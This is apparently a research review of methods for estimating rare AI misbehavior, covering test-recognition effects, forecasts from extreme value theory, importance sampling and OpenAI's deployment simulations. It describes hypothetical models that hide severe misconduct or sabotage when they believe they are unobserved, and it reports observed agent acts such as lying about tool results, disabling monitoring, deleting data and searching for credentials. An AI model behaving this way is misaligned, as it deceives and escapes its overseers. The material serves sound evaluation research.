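Even if recognizing a test barely changes a model's average behavior, it could still change the model's worst behavior. Suppose a model gives a mildly bad reply in 1 percent of conversations, whether or not it believes it is being tested. It also commits a severe act in 1 out of 10,000 conversations, but only when it believes the situation is real. Its total rate of misbehavior is 1.00 percent when it recognizes a test and 1.01 percent when it doesn't.

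A tester who compared only the totals would need about 15 million conversations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the tester counted severe acts separately, about 30,000 conversations in which the model did not recognize the test would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. But Anthropic's published suppression tests on Sonnet 4.5 used 50 or 100 prompts, and even 100 prompts would give only about a 1 percent chance of seeing one.

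The effect could also be confined to a few situations. Suppose recognizing a test changes the model's behavior in only one of 1,000 kinds of situation. In that one, the model always behaves well if it recognizes a test and does serious harm half the time if it doesn't. Recognition would then change the average rate of harm across all 1,000 by only 0.05 percentage points. A tester who picked 100 of the situations at random would have a 90 percent chance of missing that one.

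Recognizing tests could lead a model to hide severe misconduct while leaving its ordinary behavior unchanged. A model has little reason to answer a cooking question differently in a test, but it may have learned that testers look for misconduct. Similarly, if job applicants who would commit serious offenses fake more than others, an integrity test can miss most of them while its overall validity hardly changes. None of these experiments shows that models behave this way, because none was large enough to measure acts that rare. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 assumes that the model may have rare forms of misalignment, limited to particular situations, that its tests haven't found.

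A larger experiment would still need suitable prompts, because models easily recognize staged scenarios and ordinary conversations seldom offer a chance to do serious harm. The most useful prompts would come from real high-stakes work in which such chances arise naturally. Anthropic has begun to base some audit scenarios on its own staff's use of Claude, but when it tested Opus 4.6 it used paragraph-long descriptions rather than full transcripts.

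## Forecasting experiments: extrapolating from small tests to rare outputs

Most safety tests record only whether each reply was good or bad, so a model that nearly failed many times can have the same clean record as one that never came close. Forecasting methods try to measure how close a model came, starting from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a bad reply.

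Suppose two models each refuse all 100 harmful requests in a test. Every elicitation probability is below one in a billion for the first model, but a few are close to 1 percent for the second. The second model is more likely to fail on the next 100,000 requests, partly because some of those requests will probably have higher elicitation probabilities than any in the test.

Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger set will be, while Angell and colleagues estimate how often a given prompt produces a harmful reply.

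In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton compared early versions of two strategies, searching for inputs that trigger a rare output and extrapolating from the model's internal activations. They estimated how often, over random inputs, a model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token. Parulekar and Liu retested their methods on small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). For the rarest tokens, searching often found no triggering inputs, so it gave an estimate of zero. Extrapolating avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the better method depends on the use, since an overestimate may be the safer mistake in an audit of catastrophic risk.

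### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues make a forecast in five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a test set.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score above each one.
4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
5. Extend the line to a rarer share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

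The conversion in step 2 is useful because scores have no upper limit, whereas the highest probabilities bunch together just below 1. A probability of 0.001 becomes a score of −1.93, 0.5 becomes 0.37, and 0.999 becomes 6.91.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution behaves in one of three ways: it stops at a fixed limit, shrinks exponentially, or shrinks more slowly than that. The exponential case is called Gumbel. In a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the share of values above x is:

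S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

When x is large, the term e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is tiny, S(x) is close to e^(−(x − μ)/β). Taking logarithms gives:

ln S(x) ≈ −(x − μ)/β

This is a straight line in x.

The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues expect one by analogy with training, where a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power. Searching through more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but a better argument is that the highest scores in their data often lay close to a line.

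A tester with ten points has to assume the shape of the tail, because a small test can't confirm it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity of a model's replies with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the two tails seemed to have clearly different shapes, and the fitted curves passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank by a factor of 30. However, Zhou also found that the toxicity tails of four models were roughly Gumbel after a conversion that removed the upper limit on the scores.

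### A worked example

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, the tenth riskiest has 0.01 percent, and the scores of the ten riskiest prompts lie exactly on a line. If the tester samples one reply to each prompt, they will almost certainly not see the behavior. Extending the line gives the following forecast.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | −ln p | Elicitation score | Elicitation probability |
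|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The score rises by about 0.29 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt should produce a bad reply about 2 percent of the time. A user who found that prompt and tried it 50 times would have nearly a two in three chance of getting at least one bad reply.

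The forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a probability of 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent and the others stayed the same, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would quadruple to about 8 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Sampling thousands of replies to every prompt would have taken a lot of compute, so in most experiments they calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence from the model's next-token probabilities. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the model's behavior on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

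For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. It extrapolates from typical prompts instead of the riskiest ones. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
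| Error for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Error for the share of prompts above a set risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error for the chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal forecasts, which relied on typical prompts, usually underestimated the worst one. Forecasts from the line fitted to the nearly worst prompts were more accurate. They fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900.

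The 28 percent of forecasts that were off by more than one order of magnitude must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, because the average error across all forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of several orders of magnitude made little practical difference, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

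In a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or technique. Their forecasts of how often the worst prompt would produce one were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in use would be no worse than the worst in the test was off by a factor of about 3. When the worst prompt's rate rose from below 50 percent in the test to above 50 percent in the larger set, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

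The researchers also studied misconduct that no user had asked for. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, such as a sales or medical adviser, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then used test sets in which no system prompt made the model prefer the bad answer to forecast how many would do so in a larger set. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the log-normal method. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do if it could take the action.

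Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample size. A developer forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 test prompts would have to extrapolate across six orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether the linear trend holds that far.

### Prompts from real users

One model wrote all the misuse prompts for each substance from one set of instructions, so they were probably more alike than what real users send. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Their forecasts of the highest probabilities were too low for all eleven models.

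In one example from Schwarzer and Niekum, a forecast based on 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts, even though the second set was only about eight times as large. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it is not typical.

They trace the errors to three causes. Chance in which prompts enter the test tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' finding that about two thirds of their forecasts were at or above the actual value. A tail that is curved instead of straight can make the forecast too high or too low. Missing a rare kind of prompt in the test makes the forecast too low.

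This third problem can occur even when the test prompts are a random sample of real use. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 has a 50 percent chance of producing a bad reply. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90 percent chance of including none of these, while 100,000 prompts in use would include about ten. In the worked example, the tester would still forecast a worst case of 2 percent, though the true figure would be 50 percent.

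Forecasts become less reliable when the mix of prompts changes. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that people find new uses for a model. OpenAI's deployment simulations partly address this problem by starting from real traffic.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the test set to the deployment set. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

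In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst risk about as much as training directly for safety did. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was a factor of 3.3. The training set still has to include the rare kinds of prompt, or similar ones, and a developer who doesn't know which kinds are missing can't be sure that it does.

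### Sampling from a less safe version

Forecasts across prompts require an elicitation probability for each prompt, meaning the chance that it produces a harmful reply. This probability takes many samples to measure when harmful replies are rare. If a prompt produces a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who samples 500 replies has a 95 percent chance of seeing none.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from this less safe version, and then correct for the alteration. For k sampled replies x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is:

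(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 if a judge model labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. p is the probability that the original model gives exactly that reply, and q is the probability that the altered model does. The tester can calculate p and q because a language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model gives the same reply 1 time in 5. The ratio p/q is 0.0005, so each harmful reply from the altered model gets a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Multiplying 100 by 0.0005 and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original model's true rate.

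Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts from 10,000 replies per prompt. On tests of harmful requests, sycophancy and made-up facts, the estimates matched the counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

The table below adds four models to the earlier results for Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. The requests contained no tricks to get around the models' safety training.

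| Model | Requests answered harmfully, single most predictable reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

After repeated sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4, although the two models look almost equally safe in the first column. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown most of that difference.

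Rewording the requests changed the results even more. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was less than 1 in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 percent when asked how such beliefs can be "most potently spread". Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In 100 replies per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of the original requests, but to 61 percent when the researchers used the riskiest version of each.

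A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the same request in other wordings. Angell and colleagues made fairly accurate predictions by using estimates for many prompts. They used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. This tested their predictions on new wordings more than on new topics.

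The smallest estimates are also hard to check. By the rule of three, 10,000 replies without a harmful one are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting harmful replies directly. When the true rate is very low, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the replies that are actually harmful, however efficient the sampling is.

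### Harmful replies the altered model seldom gives

Importance sampling works well only if the altered model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful reply, A and B, each 1 time in 20,000, while the altered model gives A 20 percent of the time but B only 1 time in 100,000.

B has a 99.5 percent chance of not appearing in 500 samples, in which case the estimate is about half the true value. If B appears once, that one sample counts as five replies, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester who runs it once will probably get an answer that looks precise but is too low.

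Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They point out that a tester can't detect it from the samples alone, because the replies that would reveal it are missing. They try to limit it by changing the model's weights in small steps and penalizing changes that move the model too far from the original.

Angell and colleagues need examples of the bad behavior to build their altered model, and such examples may be hard to find if the behavior is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their method instead needs a measurable stand-in that makes the behavior more likely. For an AI agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, the stand-in could be the delete command.

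They tested the method on two small models and simple events, mostly whether a particular token appeared in a short text, so they could calculate the true probabilities precisely, down to 1 in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling on the smaller model. This is good evidence that importance sampling can work for extremely rare outputs, but a specific token is much easier to define and look for than a harmful act.

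Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reported less favorable results for the method of Angell and colleagues in an independent comparison, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They gave the method 1,024 samples for each of three kinds of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, and its average estimates were off by 31, 44 and 129 percent. This was a hard test for a method designed for rarer events, because the true rates were between 0.25 and 3.8 percent, high enough for ordinary sampling with the same budget to do about as well or better.

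Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. They pause it partway through its replies, make extra copies of unfinished replies that seem likely to turn harmful, and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a weight that keeps the final estimate correct on average. On the same three kinds of request, the method's estimates were off by 14 to 26 percent.

Liu and colleagues' most relevant experiment concerns behavior that testers did not define in advance. Using a small story-writing model, they estimated how often a story would pass a high threshold for toxicity. They then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The error for Angell and colleagues' method rose from 3 percent to 58 percent, and the estimate was too low. Its samples came from an altered model that had been steered toward the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.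 Most versions of Liu and colleagues' method had errors of about 2 percent or less.

Even when a method can reuse its samples, someone must define the new behavior and look for it. The same is true of the line-fitting method, because an elicitation probability is always the probability of a particular behavior.

### From single replies to agents

None of these studies tests its forecasts on a language-model agent that uses real tools. Angell and colleagues leave multi-step conversations to future work and suggest adding a simulated user. Yang and colleagues cite agents as their main motivation but test only short texts.

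Schwarzer and Niekum applied the line-fitting method to a simple agent that had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding rare traps. They used the agent's expected loss on each layout as the risk score. Their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14. The experiment shows that the method can be used for actions as well as text, but the grid is far simpler than an office computer, and its designers knew what the traps were.

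Importance sampling is particularly difficult for long tasks. The ratio p/q for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for every token. If each token in a 1,000-token reply is just 1 percent more likely under the original model than under the altered one, the ratio for the reply is about 21,000. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in one task, so small differences per token can make a few samples dominate the estimate.

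Acts with several steps are also harder to forecast. When Yang and colleagues required three particular tokens, the largest saving in computing fell to a factor of 35 if the order was fixed and 11 if the tokens could come in any order. These three-token outputs were more common than the single tokens, which explains part of the drop.

Making an agent misbehave more often can also be dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum give this as a reason to prefer extrapolation when the failures are severe. A less safe agent has to be tested in a secure environment with no access to real accounts or systems, whereas a less safe chatbot only produces text for a judge to read.

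### An act that waits for a condition

The fitted line depends on near misses, so it is useful only if ordinary prompts carry some information about the worst ones. They do when a model's safety training is slightly weaker on some requests than on others. But if a model deliberately misbehaves only under a specific condition, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from.

Suppose a model would sabotage its developer's work half the time if it found an administrator's password and believed nobody was watching, but practically never otherwise. If the test lacks that combination, the ten highest scores will reflect small, unrelated differences between prompts. A second model that would never sabotage anything could have exactly the same scores. Both models would then get the same forecast, which must be wrong for at least one of them. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that no forecasting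 method can predict the risk of rare prompts if common prompts carry little information about it.

Importance sampling doesn't solve this problem. For a prompt without the password, it would correctly estimate the chance of sabotage as near zero, because even if the altered model committed sabotage, the correction would reduce that to the original model's tiny rate. If the prompt contained the password, the tester would see sabotage in about half of ordinary replies and wouldn't need a special method.

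Forecasting could still work if the condition were a matter of degree. For example, a model's chance of sabotage might rise gradually as the evidence that no one is watching gets stronger. Prompts with weak evidence would then produce near misses, and the trend might extend to the dangerous cases. The experiments by Jones and colleagues on power and shutdown give this possibility some support, because the chance of a bad answer varied with the system prompt in a fairly regular way. But those were answers to direct questions, and the model had no reason to hide its choice.

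The hardest case is a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a prompt as not being a test. Testers can eventually find an ordinary rare condition by collecting enough prompts, but that method fails here as long as the model classifies every prompt as a test.

Schwarzer and Niekum designed their password game so that the small test set usually lacked the riskiest kind of prompt, and the forecasts were poor until they retrained the model. Their training set included that kind of prompt, but a developer worried about hidden sabotage may not know what to include. Researchers could measure how much this matters by planting a secret trigger in a model, keeping it out of the test set, and checking whether the forecast risk rises.

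## Field comparisons: forecasts checked against real use

Researchers tested the forecasting methods in the previous section on larger sets of prompts, not on what a model did after release. OpenAI's work on deployment simulation is the closest AI equivalent of a predictive hiring study. In it, Williams and colleagues forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often they did.

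### From old conversations to a forecast

In deployment simulation, the unreleased model writes new replies to past conversations, and the same graders measure misbehavior in those replies and later in real traffic. Before making the forecasts, the researchers run an automated audit of the simulated replies for untracked kinds of misbehavior. They add any they find to their list and then finalize the graders' instructions.

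Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were forbidden or unsafe content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. The 1.3 million conversations included about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

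The team preregistered its main hypotheses for GPT-5.4, recording them publicly before looking at the results. It predicted that simulation would beat two simpler methods, one that assumes each misbehavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model and one that extrapolates from tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur at a rate above about 0.003 percent.

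The team filed its first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

### Which way a rate will move

A developer may want to know whether a new model will make a given misbehavior more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the difficult prompts on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92 percent), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54 percent).

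The two methods gave different answers in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. The tested models all had a zero error rate on the difficult extremism prompts, so that test could not predict any change, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. OpenAI built the difficult set from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic.

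In the 14 cases where the real rate changed by less, simulation got the direction right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, which is about as good as chance. These errors matter less because small changes seldom affect a decision. But a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, only which ones the simulation forecasts will. In the published figures, the simulation forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5 and got the direction right in ten. That is a good record, though it comes from only three releases of closely related models.

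### A correlation of 0.91

Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and real rates across all 20 categories and three releases. Using logarithms makes a doubling count equally for rare and common misbehavior. The 0.91 is not directly comparable to the 0.42 validity of the best common hiring method, because each data point in a hiring study is a person, whereas here it is one kind of misbehavior in one release.

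Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and produced extremist content in about 5, and almost any forecast would put those two in the right order. Similarly, someone who predicts each day's temperature from the month alone will get a high correlation over a year without knowing whether tomorrow will be warmer than today.

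On the log scale, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 correlate at 0.88 with the real rates. The previous model's rates correlate almost as well, at 0.87, and using them as forecasts requires no testing of GPT-5.4.

A release decision depends more on how much each rate will change. The forecast and real changes from the previous model's rates correlate at only 0.39 across 20 categories (95 percent confidence interval about -0.06 to 0.71). Leaving out one badly wrong forecast raises the correlation to 0.73. Both correlations are probably a little too high, because any chance error in the previous model's rate shifts the forecast change and the real change in the same direction.

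### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
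| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of the simulation's forecasts were excellent, such as the one for lying about tools (misstating or inventing what a tool returned). The rate of such lies tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But across all 20 categories, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5 both for the simulation and for assuming no change. The worst error was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for assuming no change. Five of the simulation's forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

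For the preregistered comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K replies out of N, the score is:

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

Simulation scored better (lower) than the previous rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The next table gives the p-values for each version of the forecasts. A p-value here is the chance of a result at least this favorable to simulation if neither method were really better.

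| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but blind | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

None of the versions gives good evidence that simulation predicts better than the previous model's rates. The April result looked better partly because of a copying mistake, which put the previous model's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The evidence that simulation predicts better than difficult prompts is stronger, but with the forecasts filed before release, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. It was significant with the final forecasts, but only after corrections that the team made after seeing the results, so Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory.

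This scoring rule also gives rare misbehavior very little weight. When a forecast is half the true rate, the penalty is about 100 times as large for a misbehavior that is 100 times as common. Making up facts and lying about tools each affected the total score about 70 times as much as extremism did. A method could therefore pass the preregistered test while being useless for the rarest categories, or fail it while predicting them well.

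Simulation came closer to the actual rates than the previous rates did in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues suggest that the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the rates change little. Such a bias would have less effect on forecasts of whether a rate will rise or fall, because the team compared simulations of the new and old models, and an error common to both cancels out.

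OpenAI has since relied more on this kind of comparison. The forecasts in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe changes between a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol and one of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it then changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check those forecasts against real use. A forecast can test the method only if the developer keeps the measurement the same until the results are in.

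### The forecast that was 21 times too low

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information, first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a drop from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate roughly tripled to 35.2.

An error like this can arise because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running one more simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations from its own period of use. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

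real rate / forecast = (real rate / rate in the second simulation) × (rate in the second simulation / forecast)

The first ratio reflects the environment, because both of its rates come from the same model and the same kind of conversation. The second reflects the change in conversations, because both of its rates come from simulations. A forecast can be correct by luck if the two effects cancel out, for example when the simulated environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it.

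Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating simulated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch it has since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

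Before a release, a developer can also check the environment by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with real traffic. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Some of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be due to chance.

Changes in conversations may be harder to predict. These forecasts cover successive models that people used in similar ways, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest using the most recent conversations available because misbehavior rates can vary a lot from week to week.

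### Coding agents

A chatbot can reply to an old message without affecting anything else, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other systems. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict, so OpenAI has another model simulate the results of the tool calls.

Williams and colleagues simulated deployment using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own employees. As a check, they had GPT-5.4 redo the ends of tasks it had already done, and the rates of misbehavior matched the real ones just about within the margin of error (OpenAI, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). This shows that the simulated tools were realistic, but it does not test a forecast for a new model.

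The GPT-5.6 results come closer to such a test, and they concern more serious acts. OpenAI rates misbehavior by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit such acts more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring inside the company then found an increase of similar size. The card's text does not give numbers for either increase. Some of the simulated tasks also came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this one correct forecast relied partly on data from the period it was meant to predict.

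OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast a change in the other direction. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each finished the same 54,218 coding tasks from employees. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's results at level 3 or above and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53 percent. If the flags are independent, these counts are compatible with a reduction of about 30 to 69 percent. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more common.

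Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. These figures are not directly comparable because the original traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57 percent, so stated awareness does not seem to explain the reduction.

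Neither model received a flag at Level 4, which is for acts that belong to a broader misaligned plan. But by the rule of three, finding none in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. OpenAI also says the results are evidence more about its own internal use than about public use, because internal users and the public give the model different work.

### Public conversations as a substitute

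OpenAI built the models, made the forecasts, set up the graders and holds the records of real use. It is in much the same position as the test publishers who validated their own integrity tests. Preregistration makes it harder to choose favorable results afterward, but an outside researcher can't repeat the study without access to similar conversations.

The best-known public source is WildChat, a set of a million conversations that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real traffic. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category,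 they were right 64 percent of the time; guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Graders use a model's private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without it, the forecasts' average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The simulation also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though the older WildChat conversations it used came from models that did not show this behavior. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that mostly involve tool use than for the rest.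 The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies to WildChat users. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages long conversations to look for deception, resistance to oversight and other high-stakes misbehavior. The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97.

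The agreement between the two tests could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model will behave when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as going along with bad requests or making things up. If so, the tests agree because both measure general quality, and their agreement gives no information about rare, serious acts. The researchers don't know which explanation is right. Under either explanation, this is concurrent evidence, because neither ranking includes a record of serious harm in real use.

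### Rare and severe misbehavior

According to OpenAI, deployment simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and developers still need red-teaming and other targeted tests. Even above that limit, the estimates depend on very few cases. The forecast for extremism was 1.3 per 100,000, which would be two or three replies in a simulation of 200,000. The real rate was 3.5 times the forecast.

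The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a higher detection threshold. Williams and colleagues found no new kinds in their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic, which they assumed would catch any that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 0.00286 percent of conversations should appear about 20 times in 700,000, and has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team allowed for up to ten such kinds, so the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent.

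A simulation of 200,000 conversations would give the same assurance only for rates above about 1 in 10,000. The calculation also depends on the audit noticing every behavior that appears ten times. The main evidence that it would is that a simulation of GPT-5.1 would have revealed calculator hacking, but that behavior was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they checked. If a model hid its intentions from the graders, the problem could go unnoticed both in simulation and in use, and the forecast would look accurate.

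For a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which they have not yet tried. The tester divides conversations into groups, or strata, and samples more heavily from the ones where serious failures seem likelier. To correct for this, the tester weights each group's failure rate r by its share w of real traffic:

overall rate = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

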